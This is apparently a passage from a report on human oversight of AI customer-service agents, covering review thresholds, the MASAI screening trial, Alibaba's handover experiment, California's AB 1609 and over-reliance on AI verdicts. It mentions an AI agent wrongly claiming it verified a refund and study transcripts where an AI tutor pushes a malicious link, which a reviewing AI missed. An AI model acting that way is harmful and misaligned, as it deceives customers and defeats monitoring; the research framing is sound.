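In simulations with real YouTube viewing histories and invented violation probabilities, this method needed 11 to 20 percent fewer reviews than existing rules to prevent the same number of harmful views. The savings in customer service would probably be smaller, because a wrong answer to one customer doesn't spread the way a video can. Waiting can still help when the customer is likely to write back and clarify the case.

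### Moving the threshold with the queue

A company can also send fewer cases to reviewers when the queue is long. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time on quiet days and overload them on busy ones. Under their rule, a case enters the queue only if reviewing it would prevent more loss than delaying other cases would cause. They estimate the delay from the number of similar cases already waiting.

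Suppose the shop sends a new case to review only if the review is expected to save at least 5 cents for every similar case already in the queue. With 100 waiting, the minimum is 5 dollars, and with 400 waiting, it is 20. Lykouris and Weng also set aside a place in the queue for a case whose verdict would improve the classifier. Their mathematical results assume that reviewers are always right.

This approach has a serious weakness for customer service. Flags may surge because a new version of the AI agent is giving bad answers, and the rule would raise the threshold just when more customers need help. The shop should alert a manager whenever the threshold rises sharply and exempt the most severe category from the rule.

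*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) assumes that a classifier's error rates stay stable while cases wait. This is reasonable for content moderation, where decisions take minutes to hours, but less so for a shop with a month's backlog.

The same idea can govern how much work the AI agent takes on in the first place. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, model a service in which a chatbot can try each request before it reaches a person. Using the chatbot costs money, and nobody knows at the start which kinds of request it can resolve. Their system switches it on for a type of request when:

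importance × estimated chatbot success rate × number waiting ≥ V

V reflects the cost of using the chatbot. In their proof, V is 100 for 10,000 requests. Suppose the system uses this value and has correctly estimated the success rates for two of the request types in their simulations. It would switch on the chatbot for the more important type, which the chatbot resolves 82 percent of the time, once 54 requests were waiting. For the less important type, which the chatbot resolves 25 percent of the time, 445 requests would have to be waiting.

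The system learns these success rates as it works. It starts with generous estimates for types it has rarely tried, so that it tries them and learns their actual rates. Montanari and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per request, compared with a system that knew all the rates from the start, shrinks towards zero. Their only other evidence comes from artificial data, with one human agent serving every queue.

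The model also assumes that the chatbot's success or failure is known immediately. The customer with the cracked kettle thanked the AI agent and left, so the system would probably have recorded a success and sent the agent more questions about returns. A company that automates more as its queue grows needs success rates based on reviewers' verdicts, and it should expect to need more audits when automation increases.

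### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that risk scores can safely redistribute human attention comes from breast-cancer screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans.

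In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores. For the riskier scans, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, after reading the scan without them.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
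|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2 percent fewer readings, and radiologists found 29 percent more cancers per woman screened, with almost no increase in false alarms. The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. They were instructed to call women in the highest-risk 1 percent back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 percent of that group.

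The trial's main question was whether less reading would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next round of screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

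That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the upper end was below 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance for calling the new method no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent without, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, and the AI score only determined whether a second person looked. The trial therefore doesn't show that customer-service companies can safely leave low-risk conversations unread. To match the trial, the shop would need a person to read all 100,000 conversations. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from triage and how much from the marks, which may have helped radiologists notice cancers they would otherwise have missed.

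The trial's researchers also had a much better way to find mistakes. A missed cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and the researchers could check a cancer registry. The shop has no such registry for customers who never complain. The trial also used one version of one AI product in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists, whereas a shop may change its AI agent several times a year.

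The AI developer had calibrated the score to put about 10 percent of scans in each group, but only 7.2 percent scored 10. A company that plans its staffing from a vendor's expected flag rate could be wrong by a similar margin, in either direction.

### When to change the threshold

A score can mean something different after an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a mammography system. The newer one gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. For interval cancers, which emerged later, the shares were almost identical, at 44.5 and 45.0 percent. A shop that tested a new triage model only on failures its reviewers had already caught could similarly overestimate how much better the model is at finding the ones they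 missed.

Chatrath and colleagues distinguish between changes that need only a new calculation, changes that need new scores for saved work, and changes that require running the agent again. For the shop, their rules might look like this:

| What changed | What to do before setting a new threshold |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay, staffing or the estimated cost of a failure | Recalculate from existing verdicts |
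| The definition of a serious failure | Have reviewers judge saved conversations again, if the records contain everything the new definition requires |
| The triage model | Run it on saved conversations with known verdicts, choose a threshold on some and test it on the rest |
| The AI agent, its tools or the policy it explains to customers | Collect and review new conversations |

Old transcripts can't show how a new AI agent will fail, because the agent may ask different questions and get different replies. To collect new conversations, the shop could first send 5 percent of its customers to the new agent and have people read a random sample as well as the flagged conversations. If the shop expects a serious failure in 1 percent of conversations, 5,000 conversations would contain about 50 failures, enough to reveal a large change in the failure rate but not a small one.

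Until the new verdicts arrive, the shop should lower the threshold. Lowering it enough to double the number of flagged conversations for two weeks would take about 240 extra hours of reading. When only the returns policy changes, the shop can limit the extra reading to conversations about returns. Reading a random 200 of them in the first few days would take 27 hours and would probably reveal an error that affected one return in 50.

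The shop should write down in advance what result would justify raising the threshold again. Otherwise, a manager may raise it simply because the review queue is long.

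## Handing a live conversation to a person

A person who takes over a live conversation has very little time to work out what happened, unlike someone reviewing conversations flagged the night before, and the customer waiting is often irritated.

Suppose the AI agent tells the customer with the cracked kettle to pay the return postage, and she replies, "That isn't what your website said. Can I talk to someone?" How well the next few minutes go depends on what the shop has already decided about handoff triggers, staffing, information and responsibility.

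### The steps of a handover

The simplest trigger for a handover is a customer's direct request for a person, because the software doesn't have to infer what the customer wants. Other triggers rely on a supervisor's judgement or on inference. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, for example, Alibaba's software looked for signs of frustration.

Alibaba assigned each AI-handled chat to a particular worker from the start, so nobody had to find a free colleague when a problem arose. A company with a shared queue should send each case to a person with the authority to settle it. If the kettle customer reaches someone who can't waive postage, she will have to be transferred again. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults in which 13.4 percent chose repeated transfers as their most frustrating experience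 with customer service. Parloa, which sells AI agents, commissioned the poll.

The person taking over also needs to know what has happened so far. In a sample chat from the Alibaba study, a customer had paid 653 but received a refund of only 598. The AI agent replied that it had verified the refund and found no issue. The worker who took over asked for a moment to check, then asked the customer to confirm the order number. The worker then found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid it. If the screen had shown the order, the two amounts and the AI agent's conclusion from the start, the worker could probably have skipped at least one of those messages.

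A summary written by the AI agent saves reading time, but it can pass on the original mistake. A summary such as "Customer refuses to pay return postage" would encourage the worker to defend the wrong answer. In a better summary, the agent would state that the kettle arrived cracked, quote what it told the customer about postage, and list anything it had already done or promised. It should also give the reason for the handover and link to the transcript, the order and the returns policy.

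Finally, somebody must be responsible for the outcome. At Alibaba, the worker who took over became fully responsible for finishing the chat. At the shop, one named person should keep the case until the customer has her refund, even if it is escalated to a specialist. The AI agent should stop replying as soon as that person joins, and the customer should know that she is talking to a human.

### The Alibaba experiment

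The Alibaba study is unusually good evidence on live handovers because it includes a randomised experiment. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer service workers on Taobao, its main shopping site, to supervise an AI agent and 345 to handle every chat themselves. The experiment covered 680,676 chats.

From August 15 to 31, the AI agent answered the supervisors' "AI-eligible" chats, which concerned standard issues. The supervisors monitored these chats, took over when necessary, and handled all their other chats as before. Neither group had the AI agent in the first two weeks of August, so the researchers could measure how each group's results changed.

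| | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all chats | 5.8 percent | 94.2 percent | 100 percent |
| Duration | 16.8 percent shorter | 1.8 percent shorter | 3.2 percent shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | Down 0.412 | Up 0.091 | No significant change |
| Repeat contact within seven days | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

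The AI agent made standard chats quicker, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower, a large drop when the average rating is 3.57. Customers rated only 17 percent of chats, though the share was similar in both groups.

The AI agent may well have left a few more customers with unsolved problems. Repeat contact for AI-eligible chats rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points when the researchers analysed the data by day. This increase was not statistically significant, and the margin of error ran from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When they analysed the data by hour, the estimated increase was 2.5 points and was statistically significant.

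Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, these figures are strong evidence about how an AI agent and a human supervisor perform together. They don't show how much the supervisors helped, since no group of customers got the AI agent without a supervisor.

### Results by type of handover

To study the handovers themselves, the researchers paired 11,069 AI-handled chats with chats from workers who didn't have the AI agent. They matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of issue, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was. The table shows how the AI-handled chats differed from their matches.

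| | Chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover (request beyond the AI agent's abilities) | 4,879 | 19.1 percent longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional handover (algorithm detected frustration or doubt) | 954 | 40.8 percent longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker-initiated handover | 1,362 | 9.5 percent longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
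| No handover | 3,874 | 64.6 percent shorter | No significant change | Down 0.858 |

The duration figures come from a statistical model that uses logarithms, and the paper reports the model's results directly as percentages. That works for small changes but not for large ones. With the proper conversion, chats with emotional handovers were about 50 percent longer and those without a handover were about 48 percent shorter.

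Workers seem to have recovered fully after technical handovers, though it took them longer. Emotional handovers went badly on every measure. Ratings for worker-initiated handovers fell in between, and these handovers may even have reduced repeat contact.

These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the randomised results, because the researchers could match chats only on how they began. A chat is in the emotional group because the customer later became frustrated, but its match is a chat that started similarly and may have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as annoyed with a human worker, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm. The rating gap for this group is also based on only 446 ratings.

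The bias is in the opposite direction for chats without a handover, because these had gone well enough that neither the algorithm nor the supervisor stepped in. Customers still rated them 0.858 points lower than similar chats with a person. The researchers suggest that the AI agent's communication style caused the lower ratings, since repeat contact didn't increase.

When each rating change is weighted by the number of chats, these quiet conversations account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, emotional handovers for less than a fifth, and worker-initiated handovers for about a seventh. If these estimates are roughly right, even perfect handovers would not have prevented most of the fall. Alibaba would also have had to improve the AI agent's own replies.

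The experiment also tested a mid-2024 system that followed standard procedures, and current AI agents can handle many requests that would have been too hard for it. The share of chats that needed a technical handover, 44 percent, is therefore a poor guide for a company planning its staffing now. The problem of rescuing an angry customer may have changed less, but only a trial with a current AI agent could show that.

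### Late intervention and reduced effort

The researchers think emotional handovers failed because they came too late. Technical and worker-initiated handovers usually happened early in the chat, when customers were only moderately annoyed. Emotional handovers tended to happen later, after frustration had built up.

The paper's averages imply that the AI agent and the customer exchanged about three rounds of messages before a technical handover and about seven before an emotional one, which is a long time to spend with an agent that isn't helping.

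Workers also seem to have put less effort into these late emotional handovers than into technical ones, sending an average of 8.9 messages compared with 10.0. A language model that read their messages rated workers as proactive, for example explaining or following up without being asked, in 44 percent of emotional handovers and 58 percent of technical ones. In emotional handovers, workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions, but showed about the same empathy.

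The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Nobody asked the workers what they were thinking, and an angry customer may give them less opportunity to help. The differences in effort are also modest. Compared with technical handovers, the gaps in response time and number of message rounds were small enough to be due to chance.

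Pay may have contributed. Alibaba normally multiplied workers' pay by a bonus for quality, but it paid for AI-eligible chats by volume. This protected workers from losing money over the AI agent's mistakes, but gave them little financial reason to spend extra time on a customer who was already angry. A company could instead have reviewers judge workers on the part of the transcript after they take over.

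The comparison between early and late handovers is also weak because workers chose which chats to take over early, and they may have chosen the ones they could save. To find out whether timing matters, a company could make its frustration trigger more sensitive for a random half of conversations. It would need to compare all the conversations in that half with all those in the other, because comparing only those with a handover would bring back the selection problem.

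Such a test needs a lot of conversations. If earlier handovers eliminated the whole 6-point increase in repeat contact among the 8.6 percent of chats with emotional handovers, the rate across all AI-handled chats would fall by only half a point. With a repeat-contact rate of 43 percent, as on Taobao, a company would need nearly 150,000 conversations in each half of the test to have a good chance of detecting the change. Collecting them would take the shop about three months.

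### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Alibaba's supervisors monitored the AI agent while serving other customers, with about three chats open at once. A company could instead assign some workers only to supervise. They could notice trouble earlier and would have fewer distractions when they took over a chat.

The researchers see two drawbacks to specialist supervisors. Workers who no longer handle ordinary chats from start to finish may lose touch with customers' problems and become less skilled. They would also spend their days with customers the AI agent has already frustrated, which could exhaust them.

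In the experiment, mixed roles improved the chats that supervisors handled themselves. Ratings of those chats rose by 0.091 points, and the chats were slightly shorter. Supervisors also switched away from them less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other work. The AI agent seems to have freed some of their attention for customers who needed a person.

The gain of 0.091 was small, but it applied to 94 percent of chats and more than offset the larger fall on the remaining 6 percent. If both effects stayed the same size, the average rating would start to fall once AI-eligible chats made up more than about 18 percent of the total. That figure is a rough guide, because the gain might grow as the AI agent took more chats from workers.

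The gain doesn't prove that mixed roles are better. Alibaba didn't test specialist supervisors, and an AI agent that takes over routine chats might free other workers' attention under either arrangement. For a company with many emotional handovers, rotating people through supervision shifts seems worth trying. They would have time to watch closely during those shifts and keep up their ordinary skills the rest of the week.

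### The customer's right to reach a person

From January 1, 2027, Californians will have a right to human customer service from large companies, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The governor signed the law, Assembly Bill 1609, on September 28, 2026.

The final text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. During regular business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through ordinary commands, menu choices or spoken requests. The business must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep later waits to 15 minutes at a time and an hour in total.

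A large business can't present its chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if it might mislead a reasonable customer. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $10,000 for each later one.

The law is weaker than a "right to a human." A business shows a good faith effort by using commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so one customer's 20-minute wait doesn't prove a violation. Only public prosecutors can sue. The law exempts most hospital communications and some other services, and the 15-minute rule doesn't cover requests by email, web form or voicemail. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill required access to a person within 5 minutes and a complaints process for customers who couldn't get help.

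The law also doesn't specify whether the live representative who takes over must be able to resolve the customer's issue. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, asked lawmakers to clarify this while the bill was under discussion, but the final definition covers anyone who provides customer service or support for the business. A company could therefore probably comply by connecting the kettle customer to someone who can't refund her postage.

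Meeting a 15-minute limit takes more staff than the average workload suggests. Suppose the shop hands over 5,000 conversations a month, spread over 300 staffed hours, and each takes a worker eight minutes on average. That would keep 2.2 people busy. If customers arrive at random, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 13 percent would wait longer than 15 minutes with three people on duty, and fewer than 1 percent with four.

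California already had a narrower rule, which since January 1, 2026 has required food delivery platforms to provide access to a person when automation can't resolve a problem, as Morehouse explains in *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (2026). Elliott reports in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (2026) that other US states are passing laws on access to a person. A company therefore needs to check the rules wherever it has customers.

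New York City proposed its own rule in October 2026. It would require businesses to disclose automated customer service, offer customers the option of a person, and avoid sending them repeatedly to menus that don't answer their questions (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). The proposal isn't yet law.

### Choosing the triggers

The shop could start with triggers like these:

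| Trigger | When to hand over | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person, in any words | At the first request | Someone who can settle that kind of problem |
| Someone may be in danger, or the customer shows a listed sign of vulnerability | At the first sign | Staff trained in the procedure |
| The customer disputes a statement about costs, rights or deadlines | Unless the AI agent can quote the rule that settles the question | Someone who can apply the policy and make exceptions |
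| The request is beyond the AI agent's powers, or it can't open a necessary record | Before it promises a result | Someone who can take the action |
| The customer asks the same question again | If the second answer doesn't resolve it | A worker who knows the subject |
| The customer seems frustrated and still has the problem | At the first clear sign | An experienced worker |
| A supervisor expects trouble | Whenever the supervisor decides | That supervisor |

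The AI agent shouldn't argue with a direct request for a person or require the customer to explain it. It can ask about the problem to find the right person, but only once the customer is in the queue. The trigger also has to recognise abrupt requests. In the Parloa poll, more than half of respondents had tried to get around a chatbot, and 44 percent of those had done so by yelling "human" or "person" on the phone.

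More than half of the respondents also said they would give an automated system only three minutes before giving up. Many customers may therefore leave well before a 15-minute deadline, unless the shop tells them how long the wait will be and offers to call back. At night, when nobody is available, the AI agent should book a specific time and pass on the same information it would in a live handover.

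Companies should also be careful with the handover triggers that come with their software. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers into their AI products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a person finishes. Its customers therefore don't pay for the AI agent's failed attempts, but Zendesk earns more when the agent keeps the conversation.

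### Missed and needless handovers

A missed handover is a conversation that stayed with the AI agent although a person should have taken over. The easiest ones to find are those where the customer asked for a person and didn't reach one. The shop can search its transcripts for these requests, then check the log to see whether a person joined and how long that took. Joining a queue shouldn't count as reaching a person, because some customers give up while they wait.

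Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* describes similar measurements in New York City's proposal. Businesses would have to count the interactions that the system resolved without a transfer, and the interactions with customers who had already used it in the previous 72 hours. Their logs would separate customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue. But the logs wouldn't record whether the person fixed the problem, so a company should track that too.

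Repeat contact is a weak sign of a missed handover in any single case. On Taobao, 43 percent of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days, and people handled nearly all of those chats. Repeat contact is more useful for comparisons, such as whether customers return more often about damaged goods than late deliveries.

To count the missed handovers that leave no obvious trace, reviewers have to read a random sample of conversations that stayed with the AI agent. They should mark whether a person should have taken over and, if so, at which message. They should also read a sample of handovers and judge whether the AI agent could have finished the conversation properly. They should base this on the transcript up to the handover, because an easy solution afterwards can make the person's involvement look unnecessary.

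Suppose the shop hands over 5,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations. Reviewers read 200 of these and decide that 60 were needless, which suggests about 1,500 needless handovers a month. They also read 500 of the 95,000 conversations that stayed with the AI agent and find that ten needed a person, which suggests about 1,900 missed handovers a month. The shop would then be making only about 65 percent of the handovers it should. Because reviewers found only ten missed handovers, the true monthly number could be from about 900 to 3,500.

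The shop shouldn't count a handover as needless if the customer asked for it, even if the AI agent had the right answer. It should check whether these requests cluster after the same reply, because that probably means the reply is wrong or unclear. For the inferred triggers, the shop can compare how often each one leads to a needless handover and adjust those that do so most often. At eight minutes each, 1,500 needless handovers a month take 200 hours of work. That may still be justified if most of them come from the danger trigger, but it is probably too much time for failed record look-ups that a second attempt would have fixed.

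## Combining the AI's judgement with the reviewer's

Suppose a customer returns a 90-dollar toaster to the shop, and the AI agent refuses a refund because the parcel reached the warehouse on day 33 and the policy allows 30 days. She objects that she posted it on day 28. A rule flags the conversation because she disputed the decision, but the triage model rates the refusal as probably correct. In fact, the policy counts the days until posting, so the shop owes her the money.

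The shop has to decide what its reviewer sees when they open this case. It could show the triage model's score, the score with reasons, only the evidence the model found, or nothing from the model. The model's view might point the reviewer to something they would have missed. But a reviewer who reads "arrived on day 33, outside the 30-day limit" may find it convincing and approve the refusal. That would be over-reliance, which means accepting an AI judgement that the reviewer would have rejected if they had judged the case alone.

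### When people add something to the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer would. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

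The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. In another with the same set-up, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference on average.

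Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers' update for generative AI, covers 420 papers and shows the same pattern. People and AI together did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments could explain this.

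The shop should therefore try to give reviewers the cases they judge better than the AI does, but it is hard to know which cases those are.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

One answer is to use the AI's own confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind researchers tested this on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

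An AI system split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its most common verdict was its answer, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. Online raters, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote.

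The AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower for 280 sentences. The AI was right about 60.5 percent of these, compared with 71.3 percent for the raters' majority vote. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

A team with one reviewer per case should expect a smaller gain. In the next round of the experiment, individual raters were right on 67.3 percent of the 280 sentences, which would make overall accuracy about 88.7 percent. Routing also left the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, roughly 125 among the 1,638 sentences not sent to raters, going by the published figures.

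### Evidence without conclusions

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it found difficult. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
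|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 percent | 61.5 percent | 67.3 percent |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3 percent | 64.0 percent | 73.3 percent |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86 percent | about 45 percent | 69.8 percent |

(The 45 percent is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but hurt them so much when it was wrong that the overall gain could have been due to chance. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with a confidence score but no reasons. When they saw only a verdict, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

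The AI's explanations probably mislead people because they save work. When raters see a quote from a website, they have to decide what it proves, and the quote may be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. An explanation gives them the conclusion, and a wrong explanation can be as easy to read as a correct one. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task unaided.

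Even a low confidence score can make an AI's verdict look safer to follow. A rater who always agreed with the AI on these sentences would have been right 60.5 percent of the time, which is worse than raters did alone. Agreeing may still have seemed sensible, because the AI was right more often than not.

Raters over-relied on the AI despite several on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading. A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this either. The researchers repeated part of the experiment and offered a bonus, equal to the hourly rate, to raters who were at least 80 percent accurate. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse when the AI was wrong.

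Another group saw two AI outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and one with arguments that it was inaccurate. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were right only 64.9 percent of the time, no better than raters working alone. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and some may have ignored it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found similar over-reliance in a task closer to customer service. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's message praised a student effectively, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. On the messages the AI misjudged, the trained tutors were wrong 52 percent of the time without its help, 66 percent when they saw only its verdict, and 75 percent when they also saw its reasons.

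### What changed with practice

The 91.3 percent accuracy that Jain and colleagues report for routing with evidence comes from a further round in which all earlier participants could rate again. When raters had search results and quotes, their majority vote was correct on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences.

The evidence accounts for only part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The lower figure came from the first round, when raters had less practice. The ten-group experiment is a fairer comparison because those groups worked at about the same time. In that experiment, evidence improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by six percentage points, or about 0.9 points across all 1,918.

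In a later round, showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly. Working alone, they now judged 82.7 percent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 percent, and 74.1 percent of the difficult ones, up from 67.3 percent. Showing them everything, including reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

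The most likely explanation is that practised raters had learned to find and weigh evidence themselves, so the AI's searches saved them from fewer mistakes, while its wrong conclusions could still mislead them. Some of the improvement may also be due to which raters kept coming back. Routing still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent when people had no assistance.

A reviewer who handles returns every day is probably more like these later raters than the beginners. A screen that helped new staff in their first week may not help them six months later.

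### A wider test with a much smaller gain

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on many more kinds of question. The 1,886 items came from nine sources, including graduate-level science, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini and 420 people recruited online answered the same questions.

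The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the AI answered 98.3 percent of its questions correctly. They used 40 percent of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results. The AI answered 68.9 percent of these correctly, and people's majority vote was correct on 49.9 percent. The best routing method reached 69.3 percent, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the AI alone. That difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5 percent chance of detecting such a small effect.

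The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 percent of items, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy only to about 78 percent. Confidence-based routing achieved very little of that small gain.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers also tried showing people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. People improved from 43.5 to 60.9 percent when the AI's main answer was right, but only from 19.3 to 24.6 percent when it was wrong, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. Even when the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time.

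Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but people's accuracy didn't fall when the AI was wrong, although it had in the DeepMind experiments. The results show more clearly that the suggestions gave people the AI's correct answers but did little to help them catch its errors. That is a serious weakness in a tool for reviewers, whose job is to catch errors.

A third method had the AI break each question into smaller tasks and send people the ones it was unsure about. It helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but it got all 17 low-confidence deception cases wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The reviewing AI split the case into ten tasks about gardening, the subject of the conversation, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

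### Why the two studies differ

In the DeepMind study, people were right on 71.3 percent of the cases the AI was unsure about, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. In the wider study, the human majority answered 35.2 percent of the low-confidence questions correctly, compared with 37.7 percent for the AI. However well the system measures its own uncertainty, sending questions to people helps only if they are more likely to answer them correctly.

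The difference between the tasks explains much of this. Most people can check a sentence about lakes or vitamins with a web search, but few can answer a graduate chemistry question that way. Practice probably mattered too, since the DeepMind raters did the same job repeatedly and improved at it, whereas Xu and colleagues' participants each answered about 18 questions from a mix of subjects. Neither study used professional reviewers.

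The AI's confidence was also less useful in the wider study. On the deception transcripts, GPT-5-mini was right about 77 percent of the time, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration matters for ranking by risk, but it isn't enough for routing. A model that is right 77 percent of the time and reports 77 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check.

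The difference in methods also slightly favoured the DeepMind result, because Jain and colleagues chose their 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. Xu and colleagues used separate data for the two steps.

Checking a refund is probably more like fact-checking than graduate chemistry, because a trained reviewer can look up the policy and the parcel's history. But deception transcripts are the closest of the nine sources to customer conversations, and the AI's confidence didn't help there. In one set of these transcripts, people and the AI also made very different mistakes. People noticed an assistant steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI detected suspicious links.

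Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and people may outperform newer models on fewer cases. The shop can check this by having reviewers judge a few hundred of the cases its triage model is least certain about, without seeing the model's verdicts, and comparing both sets of verdicts with carefully settled answers. If the reviewers aren't more accurate than the model, the shop needs better-trained reviewers or a different way to choose their cases.

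### Getting the reviewer's verdict first

A reviewer who reads an AI summary before the conversation itself may be influenced by it more than one who reads it afterwards. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary, in one order or the other. The summary shifted their opinion by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, but only about 0.4 points when it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The participants were shoppers forming opinions, not staff applying a policy, so the effect may not be the same for reviewers.

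Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a stronger safeguard than reordering the page. According to *AI Watchdog*, such measures reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, but they don't always work. Three failed in an experiment with 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

People can also abandon a correct first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes 206 trials in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer in 81.8 percent of these trials when they had the least confidence in their own, and in 35.9 percent when they had the most. The data come from only 27 people, but suggest that reviewers who are unsure of the policy will still tend to defer to the AI.

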